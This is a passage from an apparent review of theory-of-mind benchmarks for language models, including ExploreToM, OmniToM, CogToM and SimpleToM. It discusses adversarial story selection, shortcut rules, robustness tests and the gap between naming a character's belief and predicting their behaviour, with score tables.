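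Each action is a function that takes the current state of the story and returns a new one. The state records what is true, what each character believes, and what each character thinks every other character believes, so it stops at second-order beliefs. When Beth leaves the kitchen, for example, everyone there learns that she has gone and knows that the others there have learned it too. People elsewhere still believe she is in the kitchen, and those who saw her leave know about this false belief.

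The researchers wrote these rules by hand, which limits how many actions the system can have. They made each rule cover more actions by grouping those that affect beliefs in the same way. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both visibly change it, so one rule covers both. Poisoning the apple needs a different rule, because someone who comes in later can't see the change.

### One story, step by step

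One of the printed examples takes place in a study room, where the characters move a prototype model. The table shows where each character believes the prototype is after every action. A dash means that the character has not yet seen anyone put it anywhere.

| Action | David | Sarah | Mark | Where David thinks Sarah thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David enters | – | – | – | – |
| Sarah enters | – | – | – | – |
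| Sarah moves the model to the metal filing cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | – | Cabinet |
| David leaves | Cabinet | Cabinet | – | Cabinet |
| Mark enters | Cabinet | Cabinet | – | Cabinet |
| Mark moves the model to the wooden chest | Cabinet | Chest | Chest | Cabinet |

David's exit determines who will see the next move, though it doesn't change anyone's belief about the model. Sarah knows he has gone, so after Mark moves the model, she thinks David still believes it is in the cabinet.

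The program generates its questions and answers directly from this record, without using a language model. The answer to "In which container will David search for the prototype model?" is in David's column. The answer to "In which container does David think that Sarah will search for the prototype model?" is in the last column. Other questions are about where the prototype model is now or where it was before a certain event.

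GPT-4o correctly answered that David would search in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it also answered that Sarah would search in the cabinet, although she was in the room when Mark moved the model. For Sarah this is a true-belief story, and GPT-4o may have failed it by assuming that people look where they last put something, an assumption that solves the Sally-Anne story.

### How the search chooses a story

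ExploreToM adapts A* search, a standard method for finding a good path through a very large number of options. At each step it adds three actions to an unfinished story, up to a maximum of 15 actions, and the target model answers the first-order questions about the result. Each version then gets a value, and lower is better:

f = g + h, where h = 0.1 × (1 − c)

Here g is the share of questions the target model got right. The user can also set requirements, such as three people and two rooms, and c is the share of 50 random continuations that meet them. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions correctly on one unfinished story, and 30 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements. The story's value is 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.44. A second story on which the model gets 50% right has a value of at least 0.5, so the first story ranks ahead of it in the search. Since h is at most 0.1, a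 story's value depends mostly on how many questions the model gets wrong.

The search examines only 50 unfinished versions per story, so the hard stories it finds may not be the hardest possible. It also does little better than generating many random stories and keeping those with the lowest scores. When Sclar and colleagues compared the two methods with the same budget and Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the A* stories were only two points harder, though they were 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from selecting stories that the model gets wrong, by either method.

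### From structure to prose

The finished plot is a list of bare sentences like those in the table. A language model can turn it into a story by rewriting one action at a time, which keeps the events in order. After each step, a language model checks that the recorded beliefs still hold. In one test, about 40% of the stories passed every check on the first attempt.

The prose versions were easier than the bare plots, with average accuracy of 61%, 12 points higher, partly because the rewriting sometimes states what a character knows. The rewriting also makes the answer key less reliable. A human reader who checked 100 questions on each kind of text agreed with the key on 99% for the bare plots and 89% for the prose. Sclar and colleagues therefore test models on the bare plots and use the prose only for training.

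### The scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B

The paper's best-known results, from December 2024, are accuracies "as low as" 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each is the model's lowest score across 18 kinds of story, with 90 stories of each kind. The table shows some of the other scores. In each cell, the first figure is for stories without secret watchers or distracted characters, and the second is for stories that allow them.

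| Actions, besides entering and leaving | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers | 40% / 25% | 18% / 0% |
| Moving objects between containers and rooms | 9% / 16% | 11% / 10% |
| Changing objects | 25% / 24% | 27% / 24% |
| Private chat | 77% / 59% | 75% / 66% |

All the questions are first-order, and each model faced stories selected to make that model fail. The two columns therefore come from different stories.

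A breakdown of the same experiment in the paper's appendix doesn't match the two lowest headline scores. For the stories behind Llama's 0%, it lists 31% on the interesting questions and 1% on the others. There are almost equal numbers of each, so the average is about 16%. For the stories behind GPT-4o's 9%, it lists 58% and 9%, or about 21% overall. The headline scores are close to the models' scores on the other questions, which every character would answer the same way, so they are poor evidence that the models cannot tell one person's beliefs from another's.

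Across all the stories, GPT-4o got 58% of the interesting questions right and 37% of the others, and Llama got 49% and 31%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble keeping track of events, a more basic skill. GPT-4o's answer about Sarah suggests another possible cause, which is that the model is too quick to assume people don't know what happened. A model with that tendency would make the most mistakes when everyone does know.

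*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* reports a much higher score for GPT-4o, which got 67% of 1,066 ExploreToM questions right. The 9% is for one kind of story, chosen based on GPT-4o's mistakes, so the two results don't conflict. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model, scored 61% on the same 1,066 questions, so this set did little to separate strong models from weak ones.

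### What selecting for failure does to a score

ExploreToM selects a story because the model did badly on its questions, then counts those same questions in the score. This lowers the score even if the model's errors are random. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, its errors are independent, and each story has five questions. It will miss three or more questions in about 6% of stories. Among 50 stories, there is a 95% chance that it scores 40% or less on at least one. A search that keeps this story has found one that was hard for the model, but the score doesn't measure how well the model does on unselected stories.

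Scores also depend on which model guided the search. Sclar and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about the stories found with each model, including second-order questions that the search had not used. Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral.

| Model that guided the search | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
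| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Every model did worst on the stories selected against it. GPT-4o led Llama by 11 points on the stories selected against Llama, but by only one point on those selected against GPT-4o. It led by six points on the stories selected against Mixtral, which are the fairest comparison of the two. Stories selected against one model were still hard for the others, and the three models ranked in the same order on every set.

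The ranking might change with more models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove the easy items from four older language tests. The models' ranking depended on which one served as the filter, and the filtered sets were especially hard for models built on the same base as the filter. Filtering also kept too many items on which human annotators disagreed. ExploreToM should suffer less from this last problem because fixed rules determine its answers and the 99% agreement was measured on stories the search had selected. But that check covered only 12 stories, too few to rule out a cluster of doubtful answers in one of the 18 kinds.

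ExploreToM is easiest to defend as a way to find errors. Researchers can run the search again for each new model, which avoids contamination. The results can also point to a particular weakness. On stories about containers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 40% to 25% when the search allowed secret watchers and distracted characters. A single clear mistake, like the one about Sarah, shows that a model can misjudge a simple scene, regardless of how researchers found it. To learn how often this happens, they would also need to test the model on unselected stories from the same generator. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted the generator for a test in which the model itself has to act.

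### Training on the generated stories

ExploreToM can produce stories and answers in any quantity, so Sclar and colleagues also used it to train a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 question-answer pairs from both bare plots and prose. The model stayed accurate on new ExploreToM stories with one more person and several more actions than it had seen in training. Its scores on older benchmarks changed as follows.

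| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains were largest on the benchmarks most like ExploreToM. ExploreToM includes every action in ToMi's stories, so the 27-point gain on ToMi involved little that was new to the model. The training didn't help on FANToM, whose conversations look quite different. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to the length of the conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the training texts had at most 300.

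Later studies with Qwen2.5 models found less transfer. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7B model (seven billion parameters) on 900 ExploreToM samples using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for a correct answer. Its score rose on ExploreToM (57.5% to 85.1%), hardly changed on OpenToM (59.2% to 60.0%), and fell on Hi-ToM (44.4% to 37.1%) and FANToM (27.0% to 14.5%). Zhong and colleagues also got a 7B model to 94–96% on ExploreToM, while its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

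These losses on Hi-ToM conflict with the 29-point gain in the original study. Sclar and colleagues used a different model and far more data than Sarangi and Salam, and either could explain the difference. Lei and colleagues showed that prompting alone can produce a high Hi-ToM score, without such training.

### Tracking beliefs or learning the generator's rules

Zhong and colleagues used a few simple rules to show that a model can score well on ExploreToM without tracking any beliefs. The answer to about 58% of the questions is a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together these two rules score 87%, and naming the first container instead for questions about the beginning raises this to 91%. The trained models score only a little higher, at 94–96%.

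A search for hard stories can leave such easy rules in place because it avoids a shortcut only if the target model already uses it. If the model fails because it wrongly answers as if people missed the last move, as GPT-4o did with Sarah, the search will favour stories in which they saw it, so the last container will be the right answer unusually often. Selecting stories that one model gets wrong may therefore create a new shortcut for the next model to learn.

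*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* gives mixed evidence on whether models trained on these questions track characters' beliefs. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of ExploreToM and Hi-ToM-style questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 93% on ExploreToM, but often wrote little more than the answer. It may still have tracked beliefs without writing them down. A 7B model in the same study wrote more useful reasoning. When the researchers gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini with the conclusion removed, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77%.

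The 0.5B model's score fell from 93% to 73% when it was tested on prose versions of the stories. The less reliable answer key probably explains some of this drop, but not all of it if the 89% human agreement is a fair guide. If a model had learned only that people in the room see what happens, it would have learned a real part of belief tracking and should be able to apply it in prose.

New stories from the same generator can't answer this question, because they follow the same rules as the training stories. In ExploreToM, for instance, characters who leave always assume that nothing has changed since. A better test would include characters who expect a change. For example, David might know that Mark puts everything in the wooden chest.

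## Whether a correct answer shows that the model tracks beliefs

Applying two simple rules about rooms and containers is enough to answer 87% of ExploreToM's questions, so a high score on such a benchmark could come from tracking beliefs or from using rules like these. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of belief tracking. A model that tracks beliefs should still answer correctly after small changes to a story, give consistent answers to related questions, and be able to state the characters' beliefs that its answer depends on.

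### Small changes to the story

Ullman's altered stories showed that GPT-3.5 could fail, but there were too few to show how often. In 2023 Shapira and colleagues built a larger set of 183 questions. They gave each of Kosinski's false-belief stories up to four altered versions, such as one with a transparent container, and added true-belief controls to the stories about mislabelled containers. Models did worse on the altered versions, and the researchers concluded that the models were relying on shallow rules.

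They also tested 15 models on five other sets of social questions, and compared them with a baseline that always gives a dataset's most common answer. The best model got 96% on 100 short problems about moving triangles and circles. On stories about faux pas, even the best model did worse than the baseline. An example of a faux pas is a guest saying they like every cake except apple pie to hosts who have just baked one. Scores also depended on how the models were asked to answer. On a set called SocialIQa, GPT-4 got 79% when it only chose an answer and 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

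Those models are long out of date. In January 2026 de Haan and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, using new stories based on Ullman's alterations so that the models could not have memorised them. An answer earned full credit only if the explanation was also right, and half credit if it came close or if the model corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the share of available credit. The first column of figures covers four stories in which someone moves an object that stays in plain view, either inside something transparent or on top of something.

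| Model | Moved object in plain view (4 stories) | Other alterations (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| OpenAI GPT-5, high effort | 25% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| xAI Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |

In one of the stories that every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Anyone coming back into the room would see the flower on the suitcase, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find this easy only because they picture the scene. Their results make that doubtful, since the reasoning models scored nearly full marks on the version of the mislabelled-container story based on Ullman's transparent bag. In its reasoning about the flower, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task", so it may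 have recognised the plot and given the usual answer.

### Better search or a new ability

Reasoning clearly helped Claude with the other alterations. De Haan and colleagues argue that the models already had what they needed and have become better at finding the right answer, rather than gaining a new social ability.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way solves more problems on the first attempt, but few that the original model could not solve in many attempts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.3, ten attempts give 97%. Training that raises p to 0.9 triples the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but only raises its chance of success in ten attempts from 97% to nearly 100%.

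De Haan and colleagues see the same pattern in theory-of-mind tasks. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Claude with reasoning sometimes began by listing what each character knew, a step that earlier researchers had to prompt models to take.

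This evidence is suggestive at best. Asking a model "why?" can hint that its answer is wrong. One correct answer in many attempts also proves little when there are few possible answers, because guessing between two options gives a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The researchers did not compare the reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and they leave this to future work.

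Some of the scores reprinted from Kim and colleagues (2025), which come from a reworded version of ToMi, also count against the claim that reasoning makes models more robust.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
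| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its average stayed at 64% because its score on the controls fell by as much. It had become more likely to answer as if people don't know things. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. More effort improved o1's score on the controls, so longer reasoning does not always have this effect.

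### One theory for different situations

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a theory of mind has to be an actual theory, meaning a single causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. The model has to work in any setting, so someone who understands why a man crosses a room for an apple can also understand why he waits an hour for a film. The model also has to work in both directions, from mental states to actions and back. The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024.

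In the first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about the contents of each, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

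It makes sense for Jason to choose the box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. This exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed the test of coherence because its predictions matched a model that accounts for beliefs, desires and costs better than they matched this simple rule or any of the other simplified models.

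In the second setting, the character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both films are two hours long, so he can see only one. He doesn't speak the language, so he has to rely on his beliefs about whether each film is action, romance or both. Every situation has an exact counterpart among Jason's, so a model with one theory should respond to both in the same way. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that GPT-4o's answers in one setting perfectly predicted its answers in the other, and 0 would mean no relation.

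| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well between the two settings. The researchers then tested consistency within each setting. Suppose Jason goes to the basket, believing that it holds apples and the box holds oranges, and GPT-4o infers that he likes only apples. Given those beliefs and that desire, it should predict that he goes to the basket. A stricter test used Bayes' rule to calculate from GPT-4o's predictions the inferences it should make, and compared them with the ones it made. On both tests, in both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers expected. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect agreement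 isn't enough to show that.

People might not be perfectly consistent across the two settings either. Fifty steps is a small effort, whereas a longer wait at a festival could ruin an evening or leave time for dinner. A reader could reasonably weigh the steps and the wait differently, which would lower the correlations. But that would not explain the inconsistency within a single setting, so this inconsistency is the better evidence against a unified theory in GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o, which lacks the built-in reasoning of later models.

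### Asking for all the beliefs

A correct answer reveals only a small part of how a model understands a story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the Sally-Anne story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model might correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The second answer is wrong because Bob doesn't know about the move, so he should think Alice still believes the ball is in the box. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

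OmniToM requires a model to set out the whole structure of beliefs in a story. It uses 895 stories from ToMBench, an older benchmark that covers several kinds of social reasoning. In the first stage, the model lists the facts of the story and what each character believes about the world and about the others. In the second stage, it receives a finished list and labels each statement in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it and who else has access to it. The benchmark contains 22,343 statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judges whether a model's statements match them.

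The table shows first-stage F1 scores out of 100, which reward a model's list both for matching the reference list and for covering it.

| Model | Facts | First-order beliefs | Higher orders, including second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

Models score lower on what a character believes about an event than on the event itself, and adding another level of belief makes little further difference. The second stage also suggests that models have trouble telling who knows what. They labelled access correctly for 56–75% of statements, whereas always answering "private" would score 50%. Most had particular difficulty with beliefs that only some of the characters share. Mistral Small got 91% of the private beliefs right but only 10% of these, though Gemini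 2.5 Pro got 78% of them.

The first-stage scores depend heavily on the judge. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a Llama model as judge, scores rose by 14–19 points. On 21 stories for which people had written the lists, Claude's own lists scored only 73. A model can also score low because it chose different beliefs to list. It can copy facts from the story, but a character has countless beliefs, and the model may leave one out without having lost track of it. The labelling results don't have this problem, because every model labels the same statements.

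Bawatneh and colleagues also compared the lists with the models' answers to ToMBench's ordinary questions. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models on the lists but last on the questions, with 54%, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.40, where 1 means the same order. Without Gemma it is 0.81, so most of the mismatch comes from that one model.

In some individual stories, a model answered every question correctly but listed an absent character as knowing about an event. So a model can answer correctly and still give a faulty account of who knows what. Because the model wrote the list separately, the list does not show which account it used to answer the questions.

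### Reading, record-keeping and inference

Yi and colleagues tried to separate reading and record-keeping from inference by doing part of the work for the model and measuring how much its score improved. They used FANToM and two benchmarks about people in a home: MMToM-QA, which follows one person's actions, and MuMa-ToM, in which several people act and talk.

As on FANToM, the model turns the story into a list of events and a program keeps the record. The list uses only seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell), and the program skips any action that was impossible at that point. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with different amounts of help.

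| What GPT-4o answered from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with chain-of-thought | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Its own list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Writing out the actions accounted for 59% of the total gain on MMToM-QA and 80% on MuMa-ToM, and the program's record-keeping accounted for most of the remaining gain. Much of what these benchmarks test is therefore careful reading.

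The objection that such a record nearly gives away FANToM's answers doesn't apply to MMToM-QA's questions about goals, because the record contains what a person did and saw but not what they were looking for. Given the record, GPT-4o could usually infer the goal. Its score on these questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, while its score on the belief questions rose from 85.3% to 91.0%.

Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors and found that in 27 the model had reasoned badly from a correct record. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees a packet of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, although she would probably have taken them if she had been. Questions like this are better evidence about mentalizing than questions a model gets wrong because it lost track of the story.

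Some research suggests that models have more trouble inferring beliefs than keeping track of events. Bawatneh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that models could identify what a character had perceived but still struggled to infer what the character therefore believed.

### Knowing when to mentalize

All these benchmarks, not just FANToM, make it explicit that someone's mental state matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that the benchmarks leave out the first step of mentalizing, which is deciding whether to think about other minds and how many levels deep to go. The inference comes second. Someone can go wrong by mentalizing unnecessarily, by failing to do it or stopping too soon, or by choosing the right depth but drawing the wrong conclusion.

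To measure how much of this decision the benchmarks leave to the model, they asked models to state the order of 100 questions from Hi-ToM and 100 from FANToM without answering them. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o was right for 100% of the Hi-ToM questions and 92% of the FANToM ones. Each model scored the same whether or not it could see the story, so the wording of a question was enough to identify its order. For comparison, GPT-4 had answered 59% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly.

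The models received instructions for counting nested beliefs and ignoring any mental state that a question only implied. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can choose a suitable depth by itself, and it supports Wagner and colleagues' complaint that the model never has to make this choice.

It can be difficult to decide how much to reason about another person's mind. People who are cooperating often need little mentalizing because they can rely on shared norms, and someone who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner may see threats that aren't there. In a competition, someone who thinks only one level deep may miss a deception. Partners also differ in how deeply they think, so there may be no single correct depth. Wagner and colleagues recommend tests in which the model takes part in the situation and has to decide how much mentalizing it needs as it goes.

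Errors on true-belief controls may partly reflect this untested step. When o3-mini answers as if a character who saw the move had missed it, it treats the character's belief as different from the facts, even though the story gives no reason to do so.

### Do different tests rank models alike?

If theory-of-mind tests measure one ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) assembled the widest set of tests so far, with 46 tasks and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. Most are adapted from psychology, and they cover emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. The researchers tested 22 models, which had to answer without explaining their reasoning. Each model was given each question five times with the options in different orders.

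Llama 2 models from 2023 scored about 45–55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored over 80%. Scores varied widely between tasks. Most results for emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. For perception, which includes imagining a scene from someone else's position, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

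One of the two perception tasks has 300 questions, but the language model that helped write CogToM could not produce new scenes for it. The researchers instead swapped the nouns in five example scenes, so a few repeated mistakes could greatly affect the perception score.

The See-Know task raises a more serious concern about the false-belief benchmarks. It tests whether a model understands that people who haven't perceived something may not know it. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master later. Every Sally-Anne story depends on the link between seeing and knowing, so a model that works out Sally's belief by reasoning should do well on See-Know. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the low score, because GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions.

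Tong and colleagues take such reversals of children's developmental order as evidence that models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. But children learn by looking and moving around as well as by listening, so a system trained on text could acquire the same abilities in a different order. The gap between related tasks is stronger evidence of pattern matching than the order is.

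Differences in difficulty don't show whether the tests rank models in the same order. Every model could score lower on perception than on emotion while the same model scored highest on both. The table uses the ToMBench scores that Bawatneh and colleagues report for nine models to compare the models' order on false-belief stories with their order on other kinds of story.

| Kind of story | Rank correlation with false-belief stories |
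|---|---|
| Faux pas | 0.93 |
| Strange stories, with jokes, sarcasm and lies | 0.93 |
| Hints | 0.83 |
| Scalar implicature: what words like "some" imply | 0.52 |

The models rank in much the same order on all of these tests except scalar implicature, where Qwen3 8B came second despite coming eighth of nine on false-belief stories. This agreement is closer than psychologists often find among tests given to people, but it doesn't establish a common social ability, because the nine models differ greatly in size and larger models tend to do better on most language tasks. To show a common social ability, theory-of-mind tests would have to agree with each other more closely than they agree with tests of other skills, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension.

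### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one has a skill and having it as the same thing. They follow Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their behaviour in conversation. On this view, a model that correctly predicts what people will think and do across a wide range of cases has everything that matters, regardless of how it makes those predictions.

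There are good reasons for this view. People also take shortcuts. Someone following a Hi-ToM story might well use the exit-time rule, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they lack a theory of mind. Human reasoning is also a questionable standard for a system that learned so differently. Muchovej and colleagues accept this point and designed their consistency tests so that a model could pass with a theory quite unlike a human one.

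Some researchers think it matters whether a model has a real theory of mind or relies on a shortcut. A model with a real theory should make reasonable judgments in situations far from its training data, but a model using a shortcut may not. For example, a model might assume that characters believe whatever was true when they left the room. This rule can fail if characters hear news after leaving, and a benchmark without such a scene cannot reveal that a model depends on the rule.

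In practice, people who hold either view would use much the same tests. The experiments in this section all examine a model's output rather than its internals. GPT-4o failed Muchovej and colleagues' tests because its answers were inconsistent with one another. Someone who cares only about behaviour also has reason to worry about that, since at least some of those answers must be wrong.

De Haan and colleagues would credit a model with theory of mind if it passed every variation anyone could devise, but Muchovej and colleagues allow that future models might become ever more socially proficient without having a theory of mind. That possibility matters to psychologists who want to use language models to study how theory of mind can be learned, but much less to someone who only wants to predict reliably what a colleague will do.

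## From naming a belief to predicting behaviour

Predicting what someone will do requires knowing what they believe and working out what follows from it. Researchers distinguish explicit questions, which ask what a character believes or knows, from applied questions, which ask what the character will do as a result or whether an action made sense given what the character knew. BigToM's forward-action questions are applied, but its stories include a sentence stating whether the character noticed what changed. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leaves out such sentences and asks both kinds of question about the same stories.

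### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A SimpleToM story has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

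The reader has to infer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, which requires knowing that the can is opaque and that shoppers don't open food before paying. The other two answers follow from that inference.

The stories cover ten situations in which people usually lack some information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden faults or seeing a colleague whose injury is under his clothes. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote 3,600 stories, each with a likely action for someone who doesn't know the hidden fact and another for someone who does. Three crowdworkers checked each story, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 in which none found a fault.

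In all of these stories, the person doesn't know the key fact. Gu and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that if Mary knew about the mould, a model could answer correctly from the facts alone. But without true-belief controls, in which the person does know, a model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks on the mental-state questions. Llama 3.2 1B may have been close to doing this. It got 91.8% of those questions right but only 22.1% of the behaviour questions, while the larger 3B version got 62.1% of the mental-state questions right. A high mental-state score is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out what Mary can see.

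### A gap that newer models have not closed

The table shows some of Gu and colleagues' results, including those for models they added in 2025.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
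| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Llama 3.1 405B scored 10% on judgment, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it called the action unreasonable in 90% of the stories. It may have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, or it may have judged the outcome, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad result whatever she knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, such as asking whether it was wrong of Mary to pay, but the three models they tested this way stayed below 30%. They also tested people on 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy dropped much less from one type of question to the next.

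Built-in reasoning helped some models more than others. OpenAI's o1 got 58.8% on behaviour and 32.5% on judgment, and high reasoning effort added less than two points to each. GPT-5 did worse on both than o1-preview, which is about a year older.

In October 2026, Chung and colleagues tested newer models on 297 of the stories and combined behaviour and judgment into one applied score. GPT-5.6 Luna, at low effort, got 87.2% of the mental-state questions right and 31.0% of the applied ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning switched off, got 90.2% and 55.4%. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do at full effort. The same version of GPT-3.5 got 36.5% of the mental-state questions right in the first study and 89.6% in the second, and this difference is unexplained.

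### Why reminders help

One of the stories GPT-4o got wrong is about Emily, who has a venomous snake in her toolbox. Her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but the correct answer was that the neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o made the same mistake. It reasoned that the neighbour's "primary concern would likely be safety", without addressing whether the neighbour knew about the snake. It answered correctly once the prompt also told it to think about what each person was aware of.

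Gu and colleagues found the same pattern across the benchmark. Ordinary chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8%, and the extra instruction about awareness raised it to 87.4%. The instruction also raised its judgment score from 15.3% to 86.7%.

Another test added a reminder: the model first answered the mental-state question, and that question and answer stayed in the prompt for the next question. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose to 82.8%, but its judgment score rose only to 42.2%. With both the reminder and the instruction, it scored 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgment. BigToM's sentence about what the character noticed may act as a similar reminder, which would help explain why GPT-4's belief and action scores were closer together on that benchmark.

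Chung and colleagues examined which part of the reminder helps, using 200 more SimpleToM stories and Jev, the model that selects an answer instead of writing text.

| What Jev saw before the behaviour question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Only the story | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The awareness question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The awareness question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

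Seeing the awareness question accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Jev's own answers were right 91% of the time, so reversing them usually gave it the false information that the person knew. Jev still did better than with no reminder, so much of the benefit seems to come from drawing attention to awareness. Replacing Jev's own answer with a fixed "No" didn't change any of its choices, but this is a limited test because the two answers differed in only 18 stories.

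### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured the difference between the two kinds of question as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on mental states, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Its average on the two applied types, behaviour and judgment, was 27.5%, which is 71.9 points below its mental-state score. Its overall score was 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, because the overall figure averages a near-perfect score on mental states with scores far below chance on the other two types.

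Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant social knowledge but fail to use it unless prompted. If the second is right, suitable help should raise the applied scores.

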